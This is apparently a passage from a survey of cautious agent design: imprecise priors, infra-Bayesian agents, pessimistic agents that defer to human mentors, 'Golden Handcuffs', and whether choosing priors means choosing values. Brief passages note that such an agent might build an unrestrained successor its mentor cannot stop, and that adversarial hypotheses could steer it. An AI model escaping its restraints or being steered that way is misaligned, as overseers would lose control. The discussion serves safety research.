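Outsiders can't influence the prior through the training data when a generator like TabPFN's is used, because the tables come from the designers' own program. Hollmann and colleagues chose synthetic data partly to avoid privacy and copyright problems and to keep test data out of training. Some later models lose part of this protection because they also learn from real examples. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a variant called Real-TabPFN, which is trained first on synthetic tables and then on real ones, so the people who supply the real tables also influence its prior.

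## Agents built for caution with pessimism or sets of priors

Objective rules and training data both leave an agent with a single prior. Some researchers have stopped looking for the right one and instead design agents that keep many priors at once, or that plan for the worst hypotheses they can't rule out.

### A set of priors for the coin

Walley (1996) starts from the grouping problem in the raven example, where a uniform prior's forecasts change with the list of colours. He wanted forecasts that don't depend on the list.

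Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model replaces the prior with a set of priors. For a coin, the set contains one prior for each way of dividing *s* imaginary tosses between heads and tails. The agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule. After *r* heads in *n* tosses, its forecasts of heads on the next toss range from *r*/(*n* + *s*), where all the imaginary tosses were tails, to (*r* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*), where they were all heads.

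| Data | Laplace's prior | Set with *s* = 1 | Set with *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Three heads in three tosses | 0.8 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 100 heads in 200 tosses | 0.5 | 0.498 to 0.502 | 0.495 to 0.505 |

Laplace's prior gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before any tosses and after 100 heads in 200, whereas the width of the interval from a set of priors shows how much the agent has learned. If someone draws six marbles from a bag and one is red, then with *s* = 2 the probability that the next marble is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8, whichever colours the observer lists as possible.

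The designer still has to choose *s*, the number of observations needed to halve the width of the interval. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains that a value near zero brings back Haldane's overconfident prior, while a very large value keeps the agent from ever learning anything. He suggests 1 or 2, partly so that the interval covers the answers from the standard default priors. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds 2 a very poor choice for rare failures. Suppose experts expect 1% of failures to be of a certain kind. If none of the first 38 failures are of that kind, *s* = 2 cuts the estimate from 1% to 0.05%.

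### Choosing by the worst case

An agent with a range of forecasts needs a rule for choosing an action. The usual rule is to find each action's lowest expected payoff across the priors in the set, then choose the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest. After three heads, an agent with *s* = 2 will pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, and nothing for a ticket on tails. It won't sell the heads ticket for less than $100, so at prices between $60 and $100 it neither buys nor sells.

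Caution can make an agent miss rewards. If an agent has never tried a slot machine, its worst-case forecast is that the machine never pays, so it stays with a machine that pays a dollar on half of its plays, even if the untried one pays on 80%. In the earlier example, the agent has taken 1,000 actions without an accident, a safe action gains 1 unit, and an accident loses 1,500. The worst-case accident probability is 2 in 1,002, so the agent expects to lose about 2 units on the next action and stops. It would need more than 3,000 safe actions to continue, compared with about 1,500 under Laplace's prior, and it can't add to its 1,000 once it has stopped.

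Learning can also fail completely. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2007) considers an agent that sees the tosses through an imperfect instrument, such as a camera that misreports 1% of them. One prior in Walley's set initially gives heads one chance in 20 million. After three reported heads, it still gives heads a probability of only about 0.5%, because it makes three camera errors more probable than a coin that lands heads. With a perfect camera, the same prior would forecast 0.6, since a single head would rule out a coin that never lands heads. The set contains even more extreme priors, so the interval stays at 0 to 1 after any number of reports, however rarely the camera errs. Piatti and colleagues conclude that designers need stronger initial beliefs than Walley's. Here that means someone has to decide which priors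 are too extreme and exclude them.

The decision rule is also a choice. An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret would try the unknown slot machine, since ten trials can cost at most $5, while never trying it can cost $500 over 1,000 plays. Another option is to hand unclear cases to a person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that if the person is imperfectly rational, an agent won't reliably stay under their supervision unless it models its uncertainty about what they want.

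### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism extends sets of priors to agents that act over time. Diffractor and Kosoy argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that an agent can't have the true world among its hypotheses, because the world contains the agent and perhaps other agents more complex than it is. The agent can still learn some of the world's properties, such as "every other digit is a zero". A hypothesis is therefore a set of environments that share a property, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case within the set.

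Simply updating every member of the set can make an agent abandon a good plan. In one of Diffractor and Kosoy's examples, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the agent can't randomize, its best plan is always to say "tails", which guarantees an average of 0.5. But once the coin has landed heads, either answer could earn 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan. Diffractor and Kosoy solve this by having the agent keep a record, for each environment, of what it would have earned on average had the coin landed tails. When the agent counts both outcomes, saying "tails" still guarantees an average of 0.5,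 while saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study how quickly such agents can learn. Under one kind of hypothesis they consider, each situation has a single recommended action that guarantees a minimum result, while anything can follow the other actions. An infra-Bayesian agent still puts a prior over its hypotheses, so the designer has to decide which properties of the world to include and how much weight to give each.

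### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts from a single prior and applies the worst-case rule to the posterior. The agent selects world models from most to least probable under the posterior until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models.

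Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03, and a bold plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under them. A safe plan is worth 0.5 under all three. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the bold plan. With β = 0.98, it must also consider the third and chooses the safe plan.

This agent would explore very little on its own, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human operator. The agent lets the mentor act when a random draw from its posterior suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better than the agent's worst case, or when every action has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help, though the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards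 of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened and that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the prior weight of the true world. The proof considers a doctored copy of the true world in which all rewards are zero for ever after the event, and *c* is the weight of this copy relative to the original. Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so no data can change *c*. If β is high enough, the copy always stays among the models the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The dogmatic prior for AIXI paralyses an agent in the same way, but Cohen and Hutter use the untested threat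 to prevent accidents.

The bound depends heavily on the prior. If the true world takes 600 bits to describe and *c* is one in a million, a 1% risk requires β to be within about 2 × 10^−189 of 1. Cohen and Hutter would let the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world gains weight. If its weight reaches one half, the same risk requires β to be within only 5 billionths of 1. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which assuming the worst about everything did more harm than good.

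### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an ordinary Bayesian agent similarly cautious by changing the rewards it considers possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's universal prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent that is used to good rewards therefore sees much more to lose than to gain from trying something new.

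If the agent gives a probability of *p* to receiving −L for ever, the value it expects, as an average over future rewards, is at most

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)*p*

When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With L = 999, this happens by the time *p* reaches 0.2%, and with L = 999,999, by the time *p* reaches 2 in a million.

The universal prior makes the agent wary of new events because it includes programs that describe the true world correctly until some event happens and then output −L for ever. If the event has a short description, such a program is only slightly longer than the true one, and nothing the agent has seen counts against it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if

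L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. A larger L gives further protection after a mentor has caused the event. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors have to cause it 36 times before the agent might do so itself.

Mentors also take over at random, with a probability that falls as the agent gains experience. The agent then does at least about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Unlike the 2020 result, this one includes a rate, and its safety bound doesn't depend on the weight of the true world.

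The rate is slow, however. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, mentors following the theorem's schedule act about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth. Takeovers caused by low expected value have a separate limit, which grows in proportion to L. If K + C is 50 bits, L has to be about 10^15. For a true world of 600 bits, the limit is then 5 × 10^19 such takeovers on average. The actual number may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever be much use.

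The theorems assume that the true world is computable and that real rewards are never negative. The safety result also assumes that the mentors never cause the catastrophe. No computer can run the agent, because it uses the universal prior. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and that it might build a successor without its restraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

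### Missing probability in AIXI

AIXI already contains a form of worst-case reasoning. Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to goals other than reward, so they must decide how to interpret the missing probability. It is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. They propose that it can equally well represent ignorance, using a set of distributions that divide up the missing probability in every possible way. The agent then values each policy by its worst case over the set.

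When the lowest possible reward is zero, both readings give AIXI's standard values, because the worst possible future has the same value as death. Otherwise, they can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent earns either 1 or 2 at each step, but each time it tries for 2, there is a 50% chance that the predictions end before it receives anything. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always choosing 1 is worth 1. Always trying for 2 is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the agent still expects at least 1 per step, the lowest possible reward, and always trying for 2 is worth 4/3.

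The worst case therefore depends on the lowest outcome the designer lists, as it does with −L. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that they could have kept rewards between 0 and 1 and assigned −L to the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter admit that reading missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

### What the prior still decides

Mentors reduce the prior's effect on performance. Suppose a change of universal machine makes the description of the true world 20 bits longer, so that its prior weight falls by a factor of about a million. Ebtekar and Cohen's performance bound depends on that weight only through its logarithm, so if the description was originally 600 bits long, the affected terms rise by about 3%. A dogmatic prior also does less damage, because mentors never completely stop trying actions that the agent would avoid. They eventually test even the agent's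 expectation of a punishment that begins years later.

Safety is much more sensitive to the choice of machine. If the same change of machine makes the description of a catastrophe 20 bits longer, L has to be about a million times larger to give the same protection. The designer can't calculate the required L, because no program can find the shortest description in every case and nobody has a list of all the catastrophes. Moving the threshold from −1 to 0 matters far less, because it only halves the probability of disaster at which the agent is certain to call in a mentor.

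A very large L also gives influence to hypotheses that the agent considers almost impossible. With L = 10^15, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion can lower an action's expected value by 1,000 if it predicts −L forever after that action. Christiano's simulated civilizations could use such a threat to steer the agent away from every action but one. The safety theorem means that the remaining action can't be both simple and unprecedented, but they may still have many actions to choose from.

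When there are several mentors, the guarantee covers only what none of them has done, since anything else has a precedent. If one mentor switches off an alarm to finish a job faster, the theorem no longer ensures that the agent will leave alarms on, unless the designer has set L well above the minimum. A very careful mentor avoids this problem, but the agent may then never do anything useful that the mentor wouldn't have tried.

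## Whether choosing a prior means choosing values

A designer who wants the Golden Handcuffs agent to be more cautious can raise either the size of its worst possible loss or the probability it gives to that loss. The size of the loss looks like a value and its probability looks like a belief, but raising either has the same effect on the agent.

People who say that choosing a prior means choosing values may mean different things. Some mean only that the evidence doesn't determine the prior, which hardly anyone denies. Others mean that the choice reflects aims such as accuracy and simplicity, which philosophers call epistemic because they concern knowledge. The strongest claim is that the choice reflects moral or practical aims, such as preventing harm or saving computing time. This claim doesn't follow from the other two without further argument.

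### How sure is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make moral judgments as part of their work, because they accept or reject hypotheses that evidence can never make certain, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. This is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* illustrates it with engineers who make buckles for seat belts or trouser belts.

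Suppose scrapping a sound batch of buckles costs $1,000. If shipping a faulty batch of trouser buckles costs $2,000, the manufacturer should ship when the probability of a fault is below 1/3. If shipping a faulty batch of seat-belt buckles costs $10 million, the probability has to be below about 1 in 10,000.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that a scientist doesn't have to accept or reject anything. An inspector can report a 1% probability of a fault and let each company apply its own values, so a company that makes trouser belts will ship the batch and one that makes seat belts will scrap it. Jeffrey was less sure of this view than people often assume. Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that Jeffrey thought it had "great difficulties".

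Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 1%. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of belief is not an act, so there is nothing to accept. That may be true of an ideal Bayesian, who simply has beliefs, but a learning agent's designer has to act by choosing its prior. Johnson reports a similar point by the philosopher Daniel Steel, who says that complex Bayesian analyses require choices between types of distribution and that these choices reintroduce inductive risk.

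For example, the agent with 1,000 accident-free actions stops under Laplace's prior and continues under Jeffreys's. If the designer has no evidence that favors either prior, the harm an accident would cause is an obvious reason to pick the more cautious one.

Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, tests Rudner's argument on an idealized Bayesian scientist. He concludes that this scientist doesn't have to make moral judgments in a way that defeats the ideal of value-free science, but sometimes should. He also takes seriously two reasons for keeping values out. Scientists who build their values into their results restrict other people's decisions without their consent, and may end up believing what they wish were true.

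A designer who builds caution into a prior can distort the decisions of people who rely on the system. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of a flood, but the designer of a warning system chooses a prior that raises it to 20%, to be on the safe side. A household that would benefit from a flood barrier only if the risk were above 15% now buys one it doesn't need. If the system had reported 10%, each household could have applied its own threshold. Designers should usually put their caution into the losses instead, when they can, because users can see and change a loss much more easily than a prior.

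### Underdetermination and the design of algorithms

Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer with no personal interests couldn't design a value-free learning algorithm. Every learner needs assumptions to get from its data to a prediction. Following the philosopher Helen Longino, she argues that one can't neatly separate epistemic reasons for these assumptions from social ones. For example, a preference for theories that agree with accepted ones seems epistemic, but if the accepted theories ignore women, the preference helps keep women overlooked.

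To illustrate simplicity, she uses the sleeping drug Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials did not account for average differences between men's and women's metabolism, so doctors prescribed the same dose to both. About twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have. Many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving.

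In Bayesian terms, the researchers gave no prior weight to a difference between the sexes. That was a factual mistake, and a trial that looked for a difference could have corrected it. But Johnson makes a good case that social values help explain why the assumption seemed natural and lasted so long.

Sterkenburg thinks some of these arguments are too quick, because moral or social values need not fill the gap that the evidence leaves. If David Hume was right that nothing can ultimately justify learning from experience, then moral values can't justify it either.

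He also points out that a prior can simply express beliefs about the subject. Suppose a chemist is confident that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. After examining one sample of a salt, the chemist can conclude that other samples very probably have the same form. This prior goes far beyond the evidence, but the chemist chooses it because they think it is true.

The same is true of some choices in machine learning. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. They built in the assumption that if a detector for a feature such as an edge is useful in one part of an image, it is likely to be useful everywhere in the image. This is a belief about images, and it greatly reduced the number of weights the network had to learn.

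Yet Sterkenburg accepts that practical judgments always enter too. LeCun's team trained the network on squared error rather than the number of digits it got wrong, because their method needed a loss that changes smoothly. Practical judgments also affect the choice of explicit priors. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild considers models with infinitely many parameters, about which nobody has detailed beliefs. He quotes the statistician Subhashis Ghosal, who says that people usually choose a prior for such a model because it is tractable and convenient to compute, and because it performs well in repeated use.

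Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with the ethical and social values Johnson has in mind. The motives differ, but a convenient choice can have moral consequences. If a designer models a river's height with a bell curve because the mathematics is easy, the probability of a level five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. With Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale, it is about 1 in 270. Years of ordinary readings may not show which curve is right, and the choice could determine whether anyone builds a flood wall. Someone should check the consequences of such a choice even if the designer made it only to save time.

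### Priors as attitudes to epistemic risk

Default priors depend on the loss and on the quantity of interest. Vassend (2017), in *Foundations of Bayesian Instrumentalism*, generalizes this to the view that a person's goals partly determine which prior is rational for them. Babic makes a more specific proposal in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, where he treats adopting a probability as a gamble whose payoff is accuracy. A probability is riskier the more its penalty for inaccuracy depends on what turns out to be true, and the risk-free probability has the same penalty whether the proposition is true or false.

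Suppose a learner has no evidence about a hypothesis and gives it probability *p*. Under squared error, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the hypothesis is true and *p*² if it is false. These are equal when *p* is 0.5, so a learner who wants no risk adopts the same prior as under the principle of indifference. Babic compares this with a score from the philosopher James Joyce:

penalty if true = (1 − *p*)³, penalty if false = (*p*²/2) × (3 − 2*p*)

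Setting the two equal and cancelling the cubes leaves 3*p*² − 6*p* + 2 = 0, so *p* = 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.42. Under both scores, a learner minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. The two priors therefore differ only because the scores weigh errors differently.

Babic concludes that there is a family of indifference principles, one for each attitude to error. Jaynes's preference for uniform priors combines a wish to minimize risk with a judgment that all errors are equally bad. Babic accepts that there may be practical reasons for an attitude to error. A weather forecaster, for instance, may worry more about missing a tornado than about raising a false alarm.

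Surprisingly, though, penalizing misses more heavily than false alarms can lower the prior probability of the event someone fears missing. Joyce's score gives a penalty of 1 for being certain that a true hypothesis is false, and only 0.5 for being certain that a false one is true. Babic presents it as suited to someone who mainly fears missing a truth. If the hypothesis is that a tornado is nearby, this person starts with a lower probability of a tornado than someone who treats both errors equally. At a forecast of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 if there is no tornado and 0.125 if there is one, so the risk-free forecast lies below one half. A forecaster who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would do better to leave the probability unchanged and sound the alarm whenever it exceeds 10%.

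Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, builds the learner's attitude to risk into the rule for choosing a prior. The learner decides how much weight to give a prior's best possible accuracy and how much to give its worst. Suppose there are three possible worlds. Under squared error, summed over the worlds, the uniform prior has a penalty of 0.67 whichever world is real. A prior of 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has a penalty of 0.09 if the world given 3/4 is real and 1.34 if not.

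| Weight on the best case | Score of the uniform prior | Score of 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 | Best prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.03 | Uniform |
| 3/4 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 3/4, 1/8, 1/8, in any order |

Pettigrew once argued that only the uniform prior is rational, but now thinks that many attitudes to epistemic risk, and so many priors, are permissible. His rule doesn't determine which world the bold learner should favor. The learner also has to use the rule to set all the probabilities together. With two worlds and a weight of 3/4 on the best case, a learner that applies the rule to each world separately may give each a probability of 1/4. It would then sell a $100 ticket on each world for $25 and be certain to lose $50. Pettigrew's answer is to use the rule only once, at the start, and to update by Bayes' rule afterwards.

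Nobody can infer a learner's attitude to risk from its prior alone, either. Babic notes that a learner that starts at 0.75 may be avoiding risk under an asymmetric score or taking a risk under a symmetric one.

### Beliefs and values that produce the same choices

It is just as hard to separate beliefs from values by watching what an agent chooses. Suppose that one agent gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each and values a dollar equally in both, at 1 unit. Another gives rain 0.8 and dry weather 0.2, but values a dollar at 0.625 units if it rains and 2.5 if it stays dry. For a bet that pays *x* dollars in rain and *y* dollars in dry weather, the expected values are:

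0.5 × 1 × *x* + 0.5 × 1 × *y* = 0.5*x* + 0.5*y*

0.8 × 0.625 × *x* + 0.2 × 2.5 × *y* = 0.5*x* + 0.5*y*

The two agents rank every possible bet in the same way.

Savage's theory derives a person's probabilities from their preferences. To get a single set of probabilities, it assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever state the world is in. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane objected in 1990 that no one can tell from preferences alone which prizes meet this condition. For example, suppose a dollar buys 100 yen if it rains and 400 yen if it stays dry. If an observer who assumes that a dollar has constant value infers that the person gives rain a probability of 0.5, an observer who assumes this of the yen instead will infer 0.8 from the same choices.

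Wei Dai took this further in 2009 by considering one interpretation of probability in which all possible worlds exist and the prior describes how much someone cares about each. On this interpretation, an agent with the universal prior cares more about worlds with short descriptions, and choosing the universal Turing machine means choosing what to care about. No prior would be objectively correct. Even the dogmatic prior would not be a mistake, because the agent that does nothing would care most about the worlds that punish disobedience.

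One reply is that forecasts can be compared with events. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always announces 80% has an average log loss of 1.32 bits a day, while one who always announces 50% has a loss of 1 bit. Values don't affect this score. The comparison works well for a system whose forecasts the designer can read directly, such as a network trained to minimize log loss. It works less well if the designer has to pay the agent for accuracy. The second agent believes the chance of rain is 80%, but it would announce 50% if paid in dollars, because a dollar is worth four times as much to it on a dry day.

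An agent's choices over time can also help distinguish its beliefs from its values. Suppose two agents will each trade four tickets that pay out on a dry day for one that pays the same amount on a rainy day. The first expects rain on 80% of days, as if it had already seen eight rainy days and two dry ones. The second knows that it rains on half of all days but values money four times as much when it rains. After 1,000 days, half of them rainy, the first agent's forecast has fallen to 50.3% and it trades the tickets almost one for one, while the second still trades four for one.

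Neither method helps when hypotheses predict the same observations. The dogmatic prior's punishing environment and the ordinary ones do this as long as the agent obeys. Dai's interpretation is hardest to dismiss in such cases, whereas for rain the difference between believing and caring eventually shows up in the data.

### Inferring what a person wants

Some designers want an agent to learn human goals by watching people, instead of writing the goals down. The agent then needs a prior over what people might want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing behavior can't correct this prior, even if the agent can predict everything a person will do.

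One way to explain a person's behavior is to combine a reward function, which describes what the person wants, with a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behavior if the planner is strange enough. An agent that learns from behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, and whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them is at least half the worst possible loss.

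The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Suppose a man smokes every day and says every evening that he wishes he hadn't. In this table, the lengths are invented, and a program that predicts his behavior without explaining it takes 1,000 bits:

| What he wants | How he chooses | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Health and some pleasure | Plans sensibly but gives in to cravings | 1,300 |
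| Exactly what he does | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1,010 |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | 1,010 |
| The opposite of what he does | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 1,015 |

The last three explanations are absurd, but they are only slightly longer than the prediction program, because each is that program plus a short instruction. No explanation can be much shorter than the program, since the agent could use the explanation to predict the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer because it also has to specify which of the man's actions are mistakes, and his behavior doesn't contain that information. With these numbers, a prior that halves with each extra bit makes the sensible explanation about 2^290 times less likely than the rational one.

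Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a reason, and that observation alone can't supply them. One such assumption could be that a person's regrets are evidence about what they really want. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share many of these assumptions.

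Practical methods also make assumptions, commonly that people choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(value). If a man smokes on 80% of the occasions when he could, the agent infers that he values smoking log 4, or about 1.4 units, more than not smoking. It might then try to help by buying him cigarettes. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, but they have to decide in advance which patterns count as biases.

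Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that simplicity may be enough, because a parallel argument would show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics. The comparison is useful, but two physical theories that predict the same events are equally good for building a bridge, whereas two explanations of the smoker that predict the same behavior can lead an agent to do opposite things.

The reply is stronger if the shortest way to predict a person is to describe their wants and weaknesses. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as any other. The opposite explanation, that the man wants to ruin his health and is bad at it, might be only 5 bits longer and so get 1/32 as much weight. An agent with these odds would usually try to protect his health, though nothing he did could lower that ratio. But as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, the lengths depend on the programming language,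 and a rigged one could make the sensible explanation a single digit long. A designer who relies on simplicity therefore still has to judge which explanations of people are sensible, and the people the agent is meant to help may disagree with that judgment.
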